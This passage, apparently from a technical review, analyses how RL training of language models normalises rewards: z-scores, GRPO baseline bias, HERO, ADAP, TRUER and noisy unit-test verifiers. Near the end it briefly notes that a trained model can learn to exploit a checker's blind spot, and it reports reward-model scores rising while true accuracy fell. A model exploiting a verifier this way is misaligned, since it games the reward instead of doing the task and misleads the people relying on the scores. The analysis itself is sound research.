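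Their explanation is that the stronger model's answers score above almost all the references, so a larger sample barely changes their percentiles. The standard error fits this explanation, since with one reference it is 0.50 for an answer at the 50th percentile and only 0.10 for one at the 99th.

The finding that a few references are enough is therefore a mixed result. If most training answers have percentiles near 1, the percentile barely separates them, and the stronger model's plausible mistakes get almost the same target as its correct answers. Training is then close to imitating the dataset. The experiment can't show whether this harmed correctness, because it measured success by reward score.

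The effect of these errors also depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. In this method, an error of δ in the percentile multiplies an answer's target probability by exp(δ/β), so an error of 0.25 changes the target by a factor of 12 at β = 0.1 and about 10³⁶ at β = 0.003. At β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's own answers needed relatively few references to overtake training on the stronger model's answers, but at β = 0.003 it needed many to come close. Errors on different prompts partly cancel when one network learns from thousands of prompts, which may be why such noisy targets are usable.

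For filtering, the evidence on sample size comes from *Poolwise*, which centred scores and kept the best 30 per cent of a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first used the other rated answers to the same prompt as references. Subtracting the score of one reference lowered the average helpfulness rating of the selected answers by 0.19 to 0.30 points, depending on the reward model. With two references the loss was 0.14 to 0.23 points, and with three it was 0.14 to 0.21. The loss shrank for every reward model as the number of references grew.

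They also compared one newly generated reference with twelve. The table shows the change in average rating compared with raw scores, in a separate run whose results differ slightly from those in the earlier section:

| Reward model | Three other rated answers | One generated reference | Twelve generated references | Twelve, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
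| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Going from one generated reference to twelve recovered at most 0.06 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski extrapolate from the runs with one, two and three rated answers, and estimate that an unlimited number of rated answers would still leave a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points. They assume that the loss grows in proportion to the variance of the reference mean, and three data points give the estimate little support.

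The last column applies the shrinkage correction that an earlier section mentioned. With μ̄ for the average over all prompts, its formula is

adjusted mean = μ̄ + B · [ μ(x) − μ̄ ],  with B = τ² / ( τ² + w²/12 )

Here τ² is the variance of the true prompt means and w² is the average variance among references to the same prompt. B is the share of the variance in observed means that comes from differences between the true means. It was 0.96 to 0.98, so there was little sampling noise for shrinkage to remove. With one reference instead of twelve, the same variances would give a B of about 0.67 to 0.80, and shrinkage would matter more.

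The source of the references affected the selection more than their number. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew five sets of six references, three from each of their two models, and compared the answers selected using each set with those selected using all twelve references. These smaller sets changed 3 to 6 per cent of the selected answers, while six references from only one model changed 9 to 25 per cent.

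References can also be too alike. At a very low temperature, a language model may write nearly the same answer 16 times. The reference mean is then very precise, but it reflects only that one answer, and almost any different candidate has a percentile of 0 or 1. Some repetition occurs even at an ordinary temperature of 0.7, where 173 of the 3,246 references for the checkable instructions of IFEval were word-for-word copies of a candidate, mostly because the answers were short.

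### Dividing by a small spread

References with similar scores cause the greatest distortion in z-scores. Start with rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of a group is correct, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], so a correct answer has a z-score of

(1 − p) / √[ p(1 − p) ] = √[ (1 − p) / p ]

and a wrong one has −√[ p / (1 − p) ]. For a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Centred score, correct / wrong | Z-score, correct / wrong |
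|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 / −0.500 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |

If a verifier accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets the highest z-score possible in a group of that size. This is useful if the answer is correct, but if the verifier accepted it by mistake, a wrong answer gets that score.

A uniform group, in which all rewards are the same, gives no training signal. Implementations usually replace its zero standard deviation with a small positive number, so the z-scores are all zero. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO and an answer checker, and the share of answers in uniform groups rose from about 40 per cent to 69 per cent. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems peaked at 46.3 per cent at step 750 and fell to 43.0 per cent by step 1,090. Tan and colleagues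 attribute the plateau to the loss of training signal, although the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

A modest improvement in the model can produce a rise of this size. If the pass rate on a problem goes from 90 to 95 per cent, the share of groups of eight that are uniform rises from 43 to 66 per cent.

A learned reward model almost never gives different answers exactly the same score. Suppose four equally wrong answers score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. Their z-scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Training on these z-scores encourages two of the mistakes and discourages the other two, whereas with the answer checker none of the four would have had any effect. With only two answers, the z-scores are always −1 and 1, however small the gap.

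Small gaps between scores often arise by chance in training. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with the same settings, the new versions ranked 15 to 19 per cent of answer pairs differently from the old ones. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation can magnify such a chance gap into a strong training signal.

One fix is to set a minimum for the divisor. A minimum of 0.1 would reduce the top z-score in the example from 1.34 to 0.15. The tiny constants that prevent division by zero are too small to do this, because the standard deviation in the example is 0.011. The minimum should reflect how much the reward model's scores vary for irrelevant reasons. For seven reward models in *Poolwise*, rewording the prompt accounted for 1 to 5 per cent of the variance in scores, or 10 to 22 per cent of their overall standard deviation. Some of that variation may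 shift all answers to a prompt together and so cancel, so a minimum based on these figures may be higher than necessary.

### Should training drop the division?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops an adjustment for answer length. The argument against dividing is that it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, because the rewards for those answers vary little.

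In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of answering correctly, the average update with centred rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Dividing the rewards by their true standard deviation changes this to √[p(1 − p)]. A prompt with a 1 per cent pass rate then has an update 20 per cent as large as one with a 50 per cent pass rate. Without the division, it would be 4 per cent as large.

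The division helps the model learn from problems it would otherwise almost ignore if the rare successes are real, but it amplifies verifier errors if many of those successes are false. The title of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* favours keeping the division, and the main argument for doing so is that it stabilises the size of the updates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main effect of normalisation in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They also credit Dr. GRPO with showing that normalisation choices can substantially affect stability and final performance.

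Rewards of 0 and 1 have the same scale on every prompt, so there is no difference in scale to correct by dividing by the standard deviation. A learned reward model's scores can differ in scale between prompts. Skipping the division then avoids inflating trivial differences but leaves the differences in scale uncorrected. A minimum divisor is a compromise, since it changes the z-score only when the spread is very small.

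### Does discarding uniform groups bias the baseline?

Uniform groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update, so many training programs discard them. Yang and colleagues prove that the remaining groups have a biased mean. Let p be the true pass rate and G the number of answers in a group, with rewards of 0 and 1. Over all groups, the average group mean is p. Discarding the all-wrong groups removes means of 0, and discarding the all-correct groups removes means of 1. The average over the groups that remain is

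( p − p^G ) / [ 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G ]

With a pass rate of p = 0.1 and G = 8 answers per group, 43 per cent of groups are all wrong and almost none are all correct. The average baseline in the retained groups is therefore 0.1 / 0.57 = 0.176, which is above the true pass rate of 0.1. With a pass rate of 0.9, the average baseline is 0.824, which is too low by the same amount, and with a pass rate of 0.5 there is no bias.

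For very hard prompts, the baseline is too high in every retained group. A non-uniform group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125. Yang and colleagues extend the result to graded rewards between 0 and 1. The average baseline is biased whenever the rule for keeping groups changes their expected mean, so discarding groups with nearly tied scores may cause the same problem.

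Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. With p = 0.1, the true mean and standard deviation give a correct answer a z-score of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. In a group of eight, the z-score cannot exceed 2.65, so the estimate is always too low.

Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit. The centred score of such an answer should be 1 − p, or 0.9 here, but it averages 0.7875 in retained groups. Their own formula suggests a simpler reason for this gap than the discarding of groups:

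average score of a correct answer = [ (G − 1) / G ] · (1 − p) / ( 1 − p^(G−1) )

For a hard prompt, p^(G−1) is close to zero, so a group with a correct answer is almost never uniform, and discarding uniform groups hardly matters. The remaining factor is (G − 1) / G, here 7/8. This shrinkage comes from including the answer in its own mean, and a leave-one-out mean would restore the 0.9.

Discarding groups mainly affects the wrong answers. In retained groups, a wrong answer to this prompt has an average centred score of −0.168 instead of −0.1, but every wrong answer in a discarded group scores zero. The average over all groups is −0.0875, again 7/8 of the correct value. The expected update from centred rewards therefore keeps its direction, and skipping groups whose scores are all zero can't change that. Replacing discarded groups with groups for newly drawn prompts scales up every prompt's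 expected contribution by the same factor. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased without this selection. Their theorem is right about the retained groups, but it doesn't establish that training neglects hard prompts.

Their check on real data doesn't settle the matter either, because it selects prompts by the result of a single group, while the theorem concerns repeated groups for one prompt. From each of two maths datasets, they took 50 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly in exactly one of eight attempts, and sampled 128 answers to each. On 24 problems from one dataset and 15 from the other, fewer than one answer in eight was correct, so the original baseline of one in eight had been too high. On the rest, the pass rate was the same or higher.

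### A correction that favours hard prompts

Yang and colleagues propose history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall pass rate and compares each group's share of correct answers, p̂, with it. It then multiplies each answer's normalised score by

λ · exp( ± |p̂ − C| )

The sign is positive for correct answers to prompts harder than usual and for wrong answers to prompts easier than usual, and negative otherwise. The main comparison used λ = 1.3. If C is 0.5 and one answer in eight is correct, HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's score by 1.3 · exp(0.375) = 1.89. Correcting the average shortfall calculated above would take a factor of only 0.9 / 0.7875 = 1.14, so HA-DW overcorrects by a wide margin at these settings.

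It did improve the results. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training on 7,500 problems:

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 |

Average scores also rose when Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to two other group-based methods. In five repeated runs with the smaller Qwen model, HA-DW beat GRPO on all five benchmarks by statistically significant margins. On one benchmark that they split by difficulty, the gain came mainly from hard problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

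Other factors may explain part of the gain. HA-DW led to longer answers, and when both versions could generate only 120 million tokens in training, its lead shrank from 2.2 to 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues also compared values of λ on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, and the average was 47.4 with λ = 1 instead of 48.7.

Larger groups test more directly whether the bias matters. With 16 answers instead of eight, the average baseline for p = 0.1 falls from 0.176 to 0.123, which removes about 70 per cent of the bias. Yet GRPO's average accuracy rose only from 46.5 to 47.0. HA-DW probably helps mostly by giving more weight to rare successes, whatever its effect on the bias.

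That extra weight helps only if the answers labelled correct really are correct. Yang and colleagues flipped the correct and wrong labels on a random subset of hard prompts during training. GRPO's average fell to 43.5 and HA-DW's to 44.1, which cut HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6.

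## Can an absolute check be combined with the relative score?

A relative score is misleading across prompts because it depends on how many of the references are correct. A verifier can remove that dependence if the user compares each answer only with references that have the same verdict. In the earlier mixture model, correct references have a mean score of c + Δ and wrong ones a mean of c, whatever the pass rate. Subtracting c + Δ from the scores of correct answers and c from those of wrong ones therefore gives scores that don't depend on the pass rate. This also removes the average difference between correct and wrong answers, so the user has to use the verdict to add it back.

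The simplest combination is to sort answers by the absolute check's verdict and use the relative score only to order answers with the same verdict. In an earlier example, at least 34 per cent of the answers that a percentile filter kept were wrong, despite a perfect ranking. If the user first discards the answers that the check rejects, they need the relative score only to choose among the correct ones.

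Combining an absolute check with the relative score requires a verdict on every answer. Labels on a sample of answers can help train or calibrate a reward model, but they don't show whether a particular new answer is correct.

### Separate reward bands for accepted and rejected answers

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the training method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, turns this sorting into a single number. The language model writes a group of answers to a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately for the two verdicts:

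rejected: −α + 2α · (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min + ε)
accepted: 1 − β + 2β · (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min + ε)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores among the group's answers with the same verdict, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For problems that are easy to check, α and β are 0.05, so rejected answers get values between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For training sets with problems that are hard to check, both are 0.1.

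Suppose two accepted answers score 2 and 6, and three rejected ones score 1, 3 and 8. The accepted answers get 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones get −0.05, −0.02 and 0.05. The rejected answer with a raw score of 8 no longer outranks the accepted ones. A lone accepted answer gets 0.95, the bottom of its band, because its score equals r_min.

HERO also gives answers different rewards when the whole group has the same verdict. This is deliberate, because a checker alone gives no training signal in such groups. But the best-scoring wrong answer in an all-wrong group then gets a positive advantage, which CoRPO's repaired baseline prevents.

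The narrow bands may not keep that signal small, because HERO trains with GRPO, which in its standard form divides by the group's standard deviation. Four rejected answers spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 then get z-scores from −1.34 to 1.34, the same scores they would get without the bands. The bands limit the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both accepted and rejected answers, where the gap of about 1 between the two accounts for most of the standard deviation.

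HERO also multiplies all rewards on a prompt by a weight that rises with the spread of the reward model's scores. This is meant to emphasise prompts on which the answers differ in quality, but a large prompt scale would raise the weight too. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would cancel the weight, just as it cancels a prompt scale. *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports that the weighting raised results on its easy-to-check tests from 60.8 to 62.0 per cent. Either the training left out the division or the gain came from something else, such as chance.

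### What HERO gained

The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, after a short round of supervised training, and used a 7-billion-parameter maths reward model. Each training set had 2,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers, then on two tests where GPT-4o compared the answers with the solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 per cent on the first group and 47.1 per cent on the second.

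| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. It also beat the better alternative by 2.0 to 5.6 points in all six comparisons that started from a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. The published results have no error bars, and one set of numbers looks like a copying error because the reward-model-only scores on all four easy-to-check tests are identical for two different training sets. The "hard to check" problems are those on which a generated solution failed the check, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check.

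Adding the two rewards worked much less well. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, accuracy on the easy-to-check tests was between 55.9 and 58.7 per cent, about the same as with the checker alone. A weighted sum lets a high reward-model score outweigh the checker's verdict. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a reward-model score of 6 gets a combined reward of 3, while a correct answer with a score of 2 gets 1.5.

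Most of HERO's gain seems to come from grading the rejected answers. When every accepted answer got a reward of 1 and only the rejected ones were graded, accuracy on the easy-to-check tests rose from 59.4 to 61.4 per cent. One reason may be that some rejected answers are correct. Among 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats, the checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 31.6 per cent of the correct ones. About a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct, calculated from the published rates. A reward model can raise the score of such an answer within the rejected band, but can't move the answer into the accepted band.

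HERO needs a known solution to every training problem. Without the checker, the reward model became unreliable. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100.

### What the low tail of AUROCs implies

The AUROC of 0.79 given earlier for *Hybrid Reinforcement* is the mean over the groups in one training step that contained both verdicts. The median was 0.92. The AUROC was at least 0.9 in 56.8 per cent of these groups and above 0.7 in roughly 80 per cent. A tail of low values pulled the mean below the median, including the 13.7 per cent of groups between 0.4 and 0.6, where the reward model did about as well as guessing.

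Training on the reward model alone would reward many wrong answers in those groups. HERO avoids this because it ranks answers the checker accepts above those it rejects. The tail therefore matters more than the typical group when choosing between the two methods.

But this AUROC is weak evidence about the ranking HERO takes from the reward model, because it compares answers with different verdicts, while HERO uses the order of answers with the same verdict. AUROC can't be computed for groups with only rejected answers, even though the reward model alone determines their training signal.

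The low tail may also make the reward model look worse than it is. If exactly one of a prompt's eight answers is correct and no scores are tied, the AUROC can take only eight values, so some low values will occur by chance. When the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, a high score for that answer also counts as a reward-model error.

### Deciding which answers to check

Some checks, such as running a long set of hidden tests, take a lot of time or compute, so Dughmi and colleagues use the reward model to decide which answers to check. They define h(r) as the probability that an answer with score r passes. This function can differ between prompts, so an answer with a score of 5 may be likely to pass on one problem but likely to fail on another.

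Suppose it costs c_rew to generate and score an answer and c_ver to check one, and the user wants one verified answer as cheaply as possible. Let J be the expected cost of starting again with a new answer. A check costs c_ver and saves J with probability h(r), so it is worth making when h(r) is greater than τ = c_ver / J. Dughmi and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal and that τ solves

c_ver · E[ max( h(r) − τ, 0 ) ] = τ · c_rew

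where the average is over the scores of new answers.

For example, suppose generating an answer costs 1 unit and checking it costs 10. On both prompts A and B, a tenth of the answers get the same high score and the rest get the same low score. On A, high-scoring answers pass 50 per cent of the time and low-scoring ones 1 per cent. On B, the rates are 5 and 0.1 per cent. The expected cost of finding an answer that passes is 40 units on A and 400 on B, so an answer is worth checking if its chance of passing is above 25 per cent on A or 2.5 per cent on B. An answer with a 5 per cent chance is therefore worth checking only on B. Normalising the scores cannot reveal this difference, because the two prompts have identical score distributions.

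In practice h is unknown, so the paper's algorithm, ADAP, uses only the ranking of answers to the same prompt. It works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round, it generates new answers, adds them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds and checks the highest-scoring answers in that pool. It stops at the first answer that passes. Because it never compares scores across prompts, offsets and scales don't affect it.

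If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of h. ADAP did much better in experiments than this very loose guarantee. With the same costs of 1 and 10, its average cost was 1,819 on the maths problems and 748 on the programming problems from the earlier AUROC test. Choosing the cheapest number of answers and checks for each trial in hindsight would have cost 602 on maths and 180 on programming. A single fixed number of answers and checks for all problems, chosen to succeed every time, would have cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on maths and 5.5 times on programming.

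The reward model was weak at ranking maths answers, so ADAP had to check 57 per cent of those it generated with the verifier, compared with 43 per cent for programming.

ADAP needs no labels in advance, but it needs an exact verifier for the prompt. It also can't help if the language model never produces a correct answer. The experiments left out 33 of the 60 maths problems because none of the 512 answers sampled for each was correct. ADAP would never stop on such a problem, so the user has to set a maximum budget.

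### Correcting a majority vote

When there is no known solution to check against, test-time reinforcement learning treats the most common of the model's own answers as correct and trains the model on the same questions it has to answer. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 18 of 32 answers share an error, 10 are correct and 4 contain other errors. The majority vote gives the 18 wrong answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. GRPO then gives the common error a z-score of 0.88 and the correct answer a z-score of −1.13, so training makes the error even more common.

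Their remedy is a second language model, the rectifier, which they train on other questions with known solutions. It reads a question and a candidate solution, writes a short justification and gives a score from 0 to 9. The training gives extra weight to common wrong answers and rare correct ones, the two cases in which the majority vote fails. The authors then freeze the rectifier and use it as follows:

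1. It judges one solution with the most common final answer, and a score of at least 5 makes that answer the target.
2. If it rejects that answer, it judges one with the second most common answer in the same way.
3. If neither passes, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the group gives no signal about which answer is better.

In the example, rejecting the common error and accepting the second answer would change the correct answer's z-score from −1.13 to 1.48.

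TRUER had higher accuracy than majority voting in all nine combinations of models and tests. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of rewards that matched the answers' true correctness near the end of training (for Llama, over all of training).

| Model and test | Majority vote | TRUER | Training on true solutions | Correct rewards, vote → TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 95.5 → 96.4 |
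| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 56.1 | 59.4 | 64.6 | 74.8 → 89.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME24 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 61.4 → 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-L5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 83.8 | 87.8 → 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 88.2 | 61.5 → 89.5 |

AMC23 has only 40 questions and AIME24 has 30, and most of the results come from one training run. But TRUER gained 3.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points in three repeated runs of the second row. Extra computing time explains part of the gain. When Shen and colleagues gave majority voting about as many GPU-hours as TRUER used, not counting the rectifier's training, majority voting's accuracy in that row rose to 59.1 per cent, almost the same as TRUER's.

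The correction works mostly by withholding rewards. The authors applied both rules to the same 92,160 answers from the MATH500 run, which came from 2,880 visits to questions. The number of rewarded wrong answers fell from 4,012 to 1,081, but the number of unrewarded correct answers rose from 1,088 to 2,284. The rectifier withheld a wrong target on 357 visits and replaced one with the correct answer on only 48. It also accepted a wrong second answer 25 times.

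One problem was to find the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1) / (x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but the model often answered 3. After training with TRUER, 24 of its 32 answers were correct, whereas all 32 were 3 after training with the majority vote. On another problem, the rectifier rejected the common error on all eight visits but never found a replacement, and the trained model still gave no correct answers.

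TRUER therefore needs labels for some questions, though not for the ones it trains the main model on. For MATH500, it sets aside 130 labelled questions. The method can't recover a correct answer that is missing from the sample or ranks below second place, and nothing corrects the rectifier when it accepts a plausible mistake.

### When the check makes mistakes

Real checkers make errors, and the effect depends on whether the errors affect all answers to a prompt in the same way. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, study this for programs whose reward is the share of unit tests they pass. If an error changes every reward in a group from r to αr + β, with α positive, GRPO's z-scores stay the same. If it swaps passes and failures throughout the group, each reward becomes 1 − r and every z-score changes sign.

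These simple results fail when some rewards stay fixed. In the study, an answer without a proper code block gets −0.25, whatever happens to the test results. The z-scores then stay the same only if the change would also leave −0.25 where it is. Take three answers with rewards of 1, 0 and −0.25:

| Answer | Z-score, correct tests | Test rewards multiplied by 0.2 | Test results swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
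| Passes all tests | 1.39 | 1.18 | −0.46 |
| Fails all tests | −0.46 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| Has no code block | −0.93 | −1.27 | −0.93 |

Shrinking the test rewards gives the failing program a small positive z-score, because the fixed penalty is now larger relative to them. If the test results are swapped half the time, both programs average 0.46 and the answer without code averages −0.93. Training still teaches the model to produce a code block, but gives it no information about which program works.

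Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and swapped all the results in a group with a set probability. They measured the average share of tests passed late in training, including the format penalty:

| Probability of a swap | Average reward on correct tests | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
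| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

Without format penalties, a swap probability of p multiplies the average z-score by (1 − 2p), so its sign stays correct as long as p is below one half. This helps explain why moderate noise did so little damage.

Errors in single answers are different because they change the ranking within a group. If all 16 programs in a group are wrong and the checker has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging each one, the group has an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one false pass. A single false pass gets a z-score of 3.87. Swapping the whole group's results would have no effect in such a group, since all the rewards would still be equal. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the final reward was 0.863 (from only two runs) when the errors hit single answers and 0.883 when they hit whole groups.

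In both cases, the researchers drew the errors afresh each time, so no particular wrong program benefited consistently. A checker with a blind spot makes the same error every time, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it. These controlled experiments don't test for that kind of error, but the researchers also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best reward on the real tests was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704 and later fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising.

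One run per judge isn't enough to show which errors caused the difference. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of the correct results, so wrongly rejecting them is unlikely to be the main problem. The smaller judge accepted wrong results more often. Ranking answers within each verdict doesn't protect against that error. In HERO, a wrong answer that passes the check gets a reward of at least 0.9, however low the reward model scores it.
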